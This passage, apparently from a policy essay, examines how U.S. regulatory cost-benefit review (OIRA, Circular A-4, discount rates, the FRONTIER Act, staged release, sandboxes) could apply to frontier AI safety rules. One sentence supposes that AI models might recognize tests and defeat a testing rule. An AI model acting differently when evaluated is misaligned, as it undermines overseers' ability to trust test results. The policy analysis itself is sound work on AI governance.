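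Farber likes the method because it requires only simple arithmetic and leaves the value judgment to officials, where the public can see it. But the most extreme estimates largely determine the answer. If one more expert suggested a cut of 1 in 10, the best case would rise to almost $100 billion and practically any official would adopt the rule. Someone therefore has to decide which estimates are plausible enough to include, and for AI that decision may be as contentious as choosing a probability.

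Farber also recommends Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the research organization RAND. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions to find the conditions in which a policy fails. They then redesign the policy and test it again, aiming for one that performs tolerably in most futures. For example, they might find that an AI testing rule works unless AI models can recognize tests, and then add unannounced checks. But the method requires a model of how the harm happens, and climate scientists have much better models of climate change than anyone has of AI catastrophe.

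### A conventional case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley think governments can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify much more protection against catastrophes. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

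The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The cut therefore saves, on average, 181,500 lives among 330 million Americans. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the Transportation Department used in 2021. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the argument does not depend on concern for distant generations.

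The calculation answers the complaint that cost-benefit analysis must ignore catastrophes, but it is still uncertain because the 0.1 points are a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend 0.1 points as a low bar and consider 0.5 more realistic. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error, though someone who shares Sunstein's doubts could question that figure too.

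The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety research and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and could pay for themselves by cutting the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. But that is public spending on research and policy work. Shulman and Thornley did not estimate the costs of a rule that delayed useful AI products.

### Lost innovation and the value of waiting

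Opponents of early AI regulation focus on those costs. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends "strategic forbearance", in which agencies apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence about AI. It argues that waiting has an "option value" because a regulator who waits can write a better rule later, whereas a bad early rule may shape an industry long after the rule is obsolete. ICLE also wants the cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to include a formal assessment of lost innovation, covering new firms' access to the market, competition and America's technological position.

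ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing safety rules for people on board until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, though the agency still licensed launches and investigated accidents. ICLE credits the law with helping a large industry grow. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) likewise think lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly on AI than by waiting too long.

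The spaceflight comparison works for AI harms that are limited and visible. A spacecraft crash kills the people aboard, who had accepted the danger, and investigators learn from it. But waiting for a serious AI incident is a poor plan if the first one could cost $1 trillion.

Lost innovation is also hard to measure. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* calls the cost of stifling AI "incalculable". That may be true, but if an agency may count innovation losses that nobody can calculate, it should be able to count AI disasters on the same terms.

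Option value can also favor acting early. Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while information arrives. ICLE treats the rule as hard to undo, whereas Sunstein treats the harm that way.

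For the invented rule, waiting two years would save $980 million if the lowest estimate is right and lose $19 billion if the highest is. An agency could instead adopt the rule, learn for two years and repeal it if it proved useless. The $980 million would then be the cost of insuring against the larger loss. This is attractive only if the rule can be undone, and ICLE has reason to doubt that, since firms may have built their products around it or left the market. The choice also depends on whether the agency would learn more by adopting the rule or by waiting. A rule that made developers report test results would produce some of the evidence that ICLE wants to wait for.

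Agencies could also prepare without yet imposing requirements. The essay *Radical Optionality* recommends that the government start building its capacity to regulate now, because this takes a long time and too little time may remain if the government waits for the uncertainty to clear.

### Discounting and the short life of the 2023 Circular A-4

Another difficulty is that analysts discount harms in the distant future. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, gives the extreme example of a trillion-dollar harm 500 years away, which is worth a little over $25 today when discounted at 5 percent a year. At 2 percent, it would be worth about $50 million. An agency could therefore justify spending almost nothing to protect people several centuries from now, even if the harm were certain.

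The 3 and 7 percent discount rates that agencies now use come from the 2003 edition of Circular A-4. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the lower rate represents society's preference for having benefits sooner, and the higher rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. OMB (2023) replaced that edition in November 2023, after public comment and outside peer review. The revision set a default rate of 2 percent, up from 1.7 percent in the April draft, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. It also let agencies give extra weight to effects on poorer people and take more account of effects abroad. According to the White House's *Modernizing Regulatory Review*, another aim was to account better for effects that are difficult or impossible to quantify.

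The draft had a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the footnote. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) asked for a minimum period that every analysis must cover, and a clear statement that "important" and "likely" effects include catastrophes of very low probability. They also asked for more guidance on irreversible outcomes, giving the release of an AI model's weights as a possible example.

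Their boldest suggestion was a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. Discounting assumes that people can invest a resource today and have more of it later, which they can't do with something that is gone for good. At a zero rate, Livermore's trillion-dollar harm would count in full. They cite the usual objection that a zero rate can give governments a reason to keep postponing protection.

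The revision applied to new proposals from March 1, 2024, but to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On January 31, 2025, President Trump's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed the budget director to revoke it and restore the 2003 edition. The same order created the ten-for-one requirement. Dudley, the former head of OIRA, called the revocation "the right thing to do", according to E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*. But Cordes, who had been one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, supported a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). The Center for Progressive Reform suggests that courts could reject rules based on the 2003 edition if they no longer consider it the state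 of the art.

Farber had already criticized that edition for its treatment of catastrophes. When agencies cannot give probabilities, OMB tells them to present several scenarios and consider more research, but it doesn't explain how to build the scenarios or what to do with them. He thought this guidance was probably behind the state of the art even in 2003.

For AI, the gap between the experts' estimates probably matters more than the discount rate. Their estimates for the hypothetical rule differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas avoiding a loss ten years from now is worth only about 1.6 times as much at a 2 percent rate as at 7 percent. The rate becomes important for later harms. Avoiding a $1 trillion loss in 50 years is worth $372 billion today at 2 percent and $34 billion at 7 percent.

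### Could the analysis stop a frontier AI rule?

A researcher who studied this question in mid-2024, by reading the literature and interviewing administrative lawyers, thought it unlikely, mainly because few analyses are good enough to decide anything. Cecot and Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies had put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 (22 percent). Officials often write the analysis after settling on the rule. Dudley's figures show that agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during OIRA review and that OIRA returns fewer than 1 percent, and some of those rules fail for political or other reasons.

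Courts have also accepted unquantified benefits. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a rule on financial data even though the agency had not quantified the rule's value in preventing a crisis. The court reasoned that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein argued in 2018 that a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive in court even without a break-even analysis. An agency could make a similar argument for an AI rule.

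The researcher said that most of the judgments in this work rested on two to four sources or conversations, and some on only one. About 30 percent of rules challenged in court fail, and judges less willing to defer to agencies might examine an analysis more closely. A narrow technical rule with a good analysis would also give OIRA more material for its review. The researcher guessed that fewer than 15 percent of rules have an analysis that good, though the share might be higher for AI rules.

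Several of the study's assumptions no longer hold. It described an administration that favored regulation, and it predates the return to a $100 million threshold and OIRA's review of most independent agencies' rules. The researcher did anticipate that a second Trump administration might bring back limits on regulatory costs, and that these could be a stronger obstacle than cost-benefit analysis itself.

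Executive Order 14192 has since imposed such limits. From fiscal year 2026, the budget director sets an allowance for the costs that each agency's rules may add, and an agency may exceed it only if the law requires that or the director approves in writing. The allowance counts only costs, so the invented AI rule would use up $500 million of it whether the rule prevented $10 million or $10 billion of harm a year. The order exempts regulations issued as part of a national security or homeland security function, so an agency with such a function might avoid the limit by issuing a frontier AI rule under that function.

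## Proposals to change review for fast-moving technology

OIRA can improve, delay or stop a draft AI rule, but it can do little when no agency has drafted one. Livermore, a law professor, thinks this limit matters more for catastrophic risks than discount rates or missing probabilities do, and wants OIRA to look for dangers that agencies have neglected. Other proposals would leave OIRA's job much as it is and rely on rules that seldom need rewriting, rules with a built-in way to change, or small trials before a general decision.

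### Making OIRA start action

Agencies decide what to work on in response to lawsuits, Congress, the White House and the news. No one formally compares the net benefits of different possible rules. OIRA applies cost-benefit analysis after the agency has chosen. Courts share this bias toward reviewing rules rather than prompting them, since they can strike down a rule much more easily than they can order one. Federal law lets judges compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but Livermore calls that provision "nearly a dead letter" because plaintiffs have to prove so much.

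None of this would matter if agencies regulated everything they could, because OIRA would then only have to trim the excess. Some economists have argued that agencies do this because officials want larger budgets and wider powers. Livermore replies that an agency head's pay does not rise with the budget, that expansion brings controversy and hearings, and that some appointees want to shrink the agency they run. He accepts that agencies sometimes overreach but thinks they are unlikely to do so on catastrophic risks, partly because most of the possible victims live abroad or have not been born and so cannot vote. People also tend to ignore small probabilities. A yearly risk of one in a million seems negligible over a presidential term but adds up to about 5 percent over 50,000 years.

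He adds that AI also posed a legal problem in 2022, because no agency had taken the lead on it as the EPA has on pollution, and it was hard to say whose job that would be. Politicians now give AI a great deal of attention, so the legal gap is probably the more important part of his argument today.

Livermore's remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review, which the president would create by executive order. OIRA would convene a working group from across the government, and each agency would send it a preliminary plan for finding and examining catastrophic risks within its responsibilities. After taking public comments, the group would have to issue recommendations within 300 days of the order. These could include new rules, research funding, changes to cost-benefit methods or requests for legislation. Once the government had worked through its backlog of neglected risks, the review would continue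 at a slower pace. His draft order names AI as one of the risks to cover.

He bases this on two things OIRA has already done. Under George W. Bush, Graham sent agencies about a dozen public prompt letters. One led the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with trans fat labeling, and others concerned off-center car crashes and workplace defibrillators. Under President Obama, agencies had 120 days to give OIRA preliminary plans for reexamining their existing rules. They eventually identified several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars.

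Livermore says it is hard to tell whether the two precedents were a good use of agencies' time, since the staff who answered OIRA might otherwise have worked on something more valuable. Both also suited the politics of the time, because Bush did not want to look hostile to all regulation and Obama was wary of seeming too eager to regulate. The precedents do show that OIRA can prod agencies to act when a president wants it to.

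OIRA's small staff is a difficulty. Livermore says Congress should provide more money and staff for the review, because otherwise OIRA would have to take people away from ordinary reviews. Moving them could make the delays worse for AI.

The strongest objection is that the review would produce only recommendations. An agency that agreed with one would still need legal authority, and would have to draft a rule, bring it back to OIRA and satisfy the ten-for-one order. Livermore criticized an earlier version of that policy, which required two repeals for each new rule, because it made no provision for maximizing net benefits. A president who had issued such an order might not want OIRA searching for new things to regulate. The working group would also have to rank dangers whose probabilities nobody knows, a problem that break-even analysis can only partly solve.

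For frontier AI, the review would probably be most useful for finding gaps in the law. If Commerce lacks the authority to require tests, a president could learn this in 300 days and ask Congress for that authority, instead of finding out from a court after years of work on a rule.

### Rules that need less rewriting

People who worry about slow review often assume that AI rules will need constant revision. Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* for rules that avoid this. They say that a fixed "guardrail", such as a required design or a uniform test, suits AI badly because the technology has too many uses and changes too quickly. It may also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a regulator bans developers from using data on race, for example, a model may still discriminate by using zip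 codes, and the ban may stop the developer from detecting this.

Their alternative is management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash held by a person. Each firm has to identify what its AI could do wrong, write a plan to prevent it, carry out the plan, check the results and revise. The regulator may require particular steps, such as adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), and may inspect the firm's records or send in outside auditors. Riskier systems would get closer oversight. For example, a firm whose model had leaked sensitive data might need more frequent monitoring or even the regulator's approval of its plan.

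Coglianese and Crum illustrate the idea with a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a person, and the human driver was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. A regulator would not have needed to know beforehand which test was missing.

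Evidence from other fields is encouraging but not specific to AI. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic air pollution fell in states that required factories to plan for preventing it, and foodborne illness declined after food companies had to plan for hazards. They warn that good results are never guaranteed. An AI developer also may not know what its next model will be able to do, whereas a meat plant knows roughly which bacteria to look for. Coglianese and Crum see hard-to-specify harms as a reason to require firms to plan, since nobody outside the firm is better placed to search for them.

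They recommend using benefit-cost analysis to decide when to regulate AI, and they want regulators to compare AI's mistakes with those of the people or systems it would replace. OIRA would still have a problem reviewing a management-based AI rule, because Circular A-4 calls for an estimate of the rule's costs and benefits, which depend on plans that companies have not written yet.

Suppose Commerce requires five developers to write and follow their own plans, rather than prescribing a test for cyberattack skills. Writing and auditing each plan costs $4 million a year, or $20 million for all five. The safeguards might cost each company from $5 million to $100 million, for a total of between $45 million and $520 million. OIRA could not be sure that the rule would pass the $100 million threshold for a full analysis.

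The department could still do a break-even calculation. For the $20 billion cyber disaster in the earlier example, the cheap version pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by about 0.2 percentage points. The expensive version would have to cut it by 2.6 points, which is nearly all of the risk if the chance is 3 percent to begin with.

A company that writes a thin plan spends little and prevents little harm, so analysts would have to avoid pairing the lowest cost with the highest benefit. They would do better to show OIRA a few plausible plans, from minimal to thorough, and estimate the costs and benefits of each. They could base the first estimates on what developers already do, though a company that already follows a good plan would add nothing to the rule's costs or benefits. The rule could also require companies to report what they spent and what they found, which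 would give OIRA much better figures if it reviewed the rule again.

The main objection to requiring safety plans is that a firm can produce an impressive plan without becoming safer. Regulators need to be able to recognize when this happens, which takes the same expertise that agencies may lack for writing prescriptive rules. Flexibility also moves many decisions from the rule to its enforcement. OIRA would review the general duty to have an adequate plan, but usually not the later decision that one company's plan is inadequate. This makes the system faster but leaves the most important decisions outside central review.

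Coglianese and Crum would keep some fixed rules. A regulator could, for instance, require chatbots to offer crisis line information when a user asks how to self-harm. A rule that narrow is easier for OIRA to assess, and developers would still need their own plans for dangers that nobody has listed.

### Expiry dates and rules that can be updated

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless officials renew it, which forces them to reconsider it. Congress can also put an expiry date in a statute. In June 2026, for example, Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

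The same device works badly for a federal safety rule if renewal is slow. If a rule expires after three years and a replacement takes the usual two and a half, the agency has to start on the replacement six months after the first rule takes effect, before it has learned much. An administration that disliked the rule could also let it lapse without having to defend a repeal. A scheduled review avoids a lapse because the rule stays in force during the review, but the agency may not act on what it finds.

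Scholars at Georgetown University have proposed replacing one large rulemaking with a series of smaller, faster ones. OIRA review could use up much of the time saved. If an agency revised a significant rule every year, two reviews of typical length would keep it at OIRA for five months of each year. The shorter 45-day review would rarely be available, because it requires that the facts have not changed, and new facts would be the usual reason for revising an AI rule. OIRA could instead review the update method once and then treat routine updates as not significant. Companies might object that they can't build products around requirements that change every year.

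The frontier AI bills of 2026 contain several of these devices. The most detailed example is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce what the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) calls "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority".

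The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue three sets of rules. These would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, govern the licensing of independent organizations that assess developers, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The Under Secretary would have to review the framework requirements at least once a year.

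The bill's rulemaking section does not mention OIRA or require a cost-benefit analysis of the rules. It does not exempt them from central review either, so Executive Order 12866 would presumably apply to any that are significant. That would make the 180-day deadline very hard to meet. Two 90-day reviews would take up all of it, and two of more typical length would leave about a month for drafting, public comment and replies. Commerce would also have to find an Under Secretary and hire staff in that month or during the reviews. If a legal deadline is too short for normal review, however, the order requires the agency to notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the review procedures as far as is practicable.

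Even a deadline that the agency misses may help with Livermore's problem of inaction, because courts are generally more willing to enforce a specific date than a vague duty to regulate.

The thresholds in the bill are less well designed. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some duties apply only to developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary would review these figures at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, with effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, but could not lower them. This restriction protects smaller developers from an agency that wants to expand its reach, but it can conflict with the bill's requirement that each threshold cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers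 get the same abilities from less computing. If the amount needed fell by half each year, a model that required 10^26 operations today would require a quarter of that in two years, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to keep it covered.

Other parts of the bill would adapt without any new rule. Large developers would write their own safety frameworks and review them every year, much as Coglianese and Crum recommend. For the very largest, a licensed assessor would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. An assessor could lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Commerce Secretary could also order the immediate suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the basis for the order. The government did not publicly state its basis when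 it used export controls against Anthropic in June. OIRA would probably review none of these steps, since they are private documents or orders aimed at one firm.

The bill does apply a cost-benefit test to models. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If the test is read as ordinary arithmetic, a model worth $10 billion a year could pass with almost a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If assessors' estimates of that chance ran from 0.1 to 5 percent, the test would be inconclusive. The bill therefore leaves private assessors to deal with unknown probabilities every time they evaluate a developer.

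According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. They compare it with two newer proposals. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

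The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this wait the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. Eighteen months is long by the industry's standards, but it is already ambitious for an economically significant rule, which usually takes about 30 months. It also leaves time for OIRA review, which the 180 days in the July FRONTIER Act do not. The emergency powers are probably the better way to keep up with AI, provided that officials use them only for emergencies.

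### Learning from limited trials

Under all of these approaches, officials still judge an AI system or a rule mostly from predictions. A trial could give them some evidence first. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) have modeled a two-stage release policy, in which a new AI system goes to a limited group of users and gets a general release only if that stage goes well.

A limited trial can be better than approving or banning a system outright. Suppose a new model would bring $1 billion in benefits but has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would do $15 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1.5 billion, so a regulator who had to decide at once would refuse. If 1 percent of users try the model first, the trial has an expected benefit of $10 million and an expected harm of $15 million, a net loss of $5 million. If the trial always exposes the flaw, the regulator can then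 release the model in the nine cases out of ten where it is sound, for an expected gain of about $895 million.

Real trials miss some flaws. If this one caught the flaw only half the time, the expected gain would drop to about $195 million. If it caught the flaw less than about 36 percent of the time, the regulator would do better to ban the model. So the benefit of waiting depends on whether the trial can detect the kind of harm people fear.

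Staged release also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for bad medical advice or biased hiring software, but it fails for a model that could help one person carry out a devastating cyberattack, because the attacker might be among the first 1 percent of users. Such a model would have to go first to trusted testers, who may not behave as attackers would. This is the most serious objection to staged release for frontier AI, and it applies to the very disasters that are hardest to predict.

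The policy would let OIRA assess the general scheme once. Regulators would then decide about each model using new evidence. The scheme would still need a legal basis and an agency able to interpret the results.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a regulatory sandbox, in which a company gets temporary relief from certain rules so that it can try something new while officials watch. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would grant the exemptions to individual businesses. These exemptions could help where an old rule blocks a useful AI product and a formal repeal would take years.

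Goodwin, policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, which has long criticized OIRA, argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the bill would produce political favors and very little learning. In his view, OIRA has given whole industries relief from regulation with little transparency, and the bill would extend this practice to individual firms, which he expects to be more corrupting. A company seeking a waiver might, for example, donate to a presidential library. He points to existing practice under President Trump: officials set up an email address for factories that wanted exemptions from air pollution standards, and Pfizer received temporary relief from a drug tariff after agreeing to charge state Medicaid programs less for some of its products.

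The comparison is a little unfair to OIRA, which cannot exempt a company from a rule, and any change it obtains has to appear in a rule that the agency publishes and defends in court. Most waivers under the bill would presumably not go to OIRA, because each would concern a single firm. This strengthens Goodwin's worry about favoritism, since the waivers would escape even OIRA's limited scrutiny.

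Goodwin does not oppose all waivers. Congress has long allowed them in laws on the environment, workplace safety and railroads. Under those laws, agency heads decide, and the public has some opportunity to see and comment on the decision. A sandbox on that model would be slower, though probably still faster than repealing a rule.

Regulators might learn less than they hope even from an honest sandbox. Companies that expect to do well are the most likely to apply, so their results could make a rule look less necessary than it is. Officials would need to publish the outcomes, including failures, and compare them with those of similar firms that stayed under the rule. A sandbox also tests only whether less regulation would be safe. To find out whether a new safety requirement is worth its cost, an agency could run a pilot that asks a few developers to follow the imagined testing rule for a year,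 then measure what it cost and the problems it caught. M-21-06 already tells agencies to consider pilot programs, so this would not require a new law if the developers volunteered.
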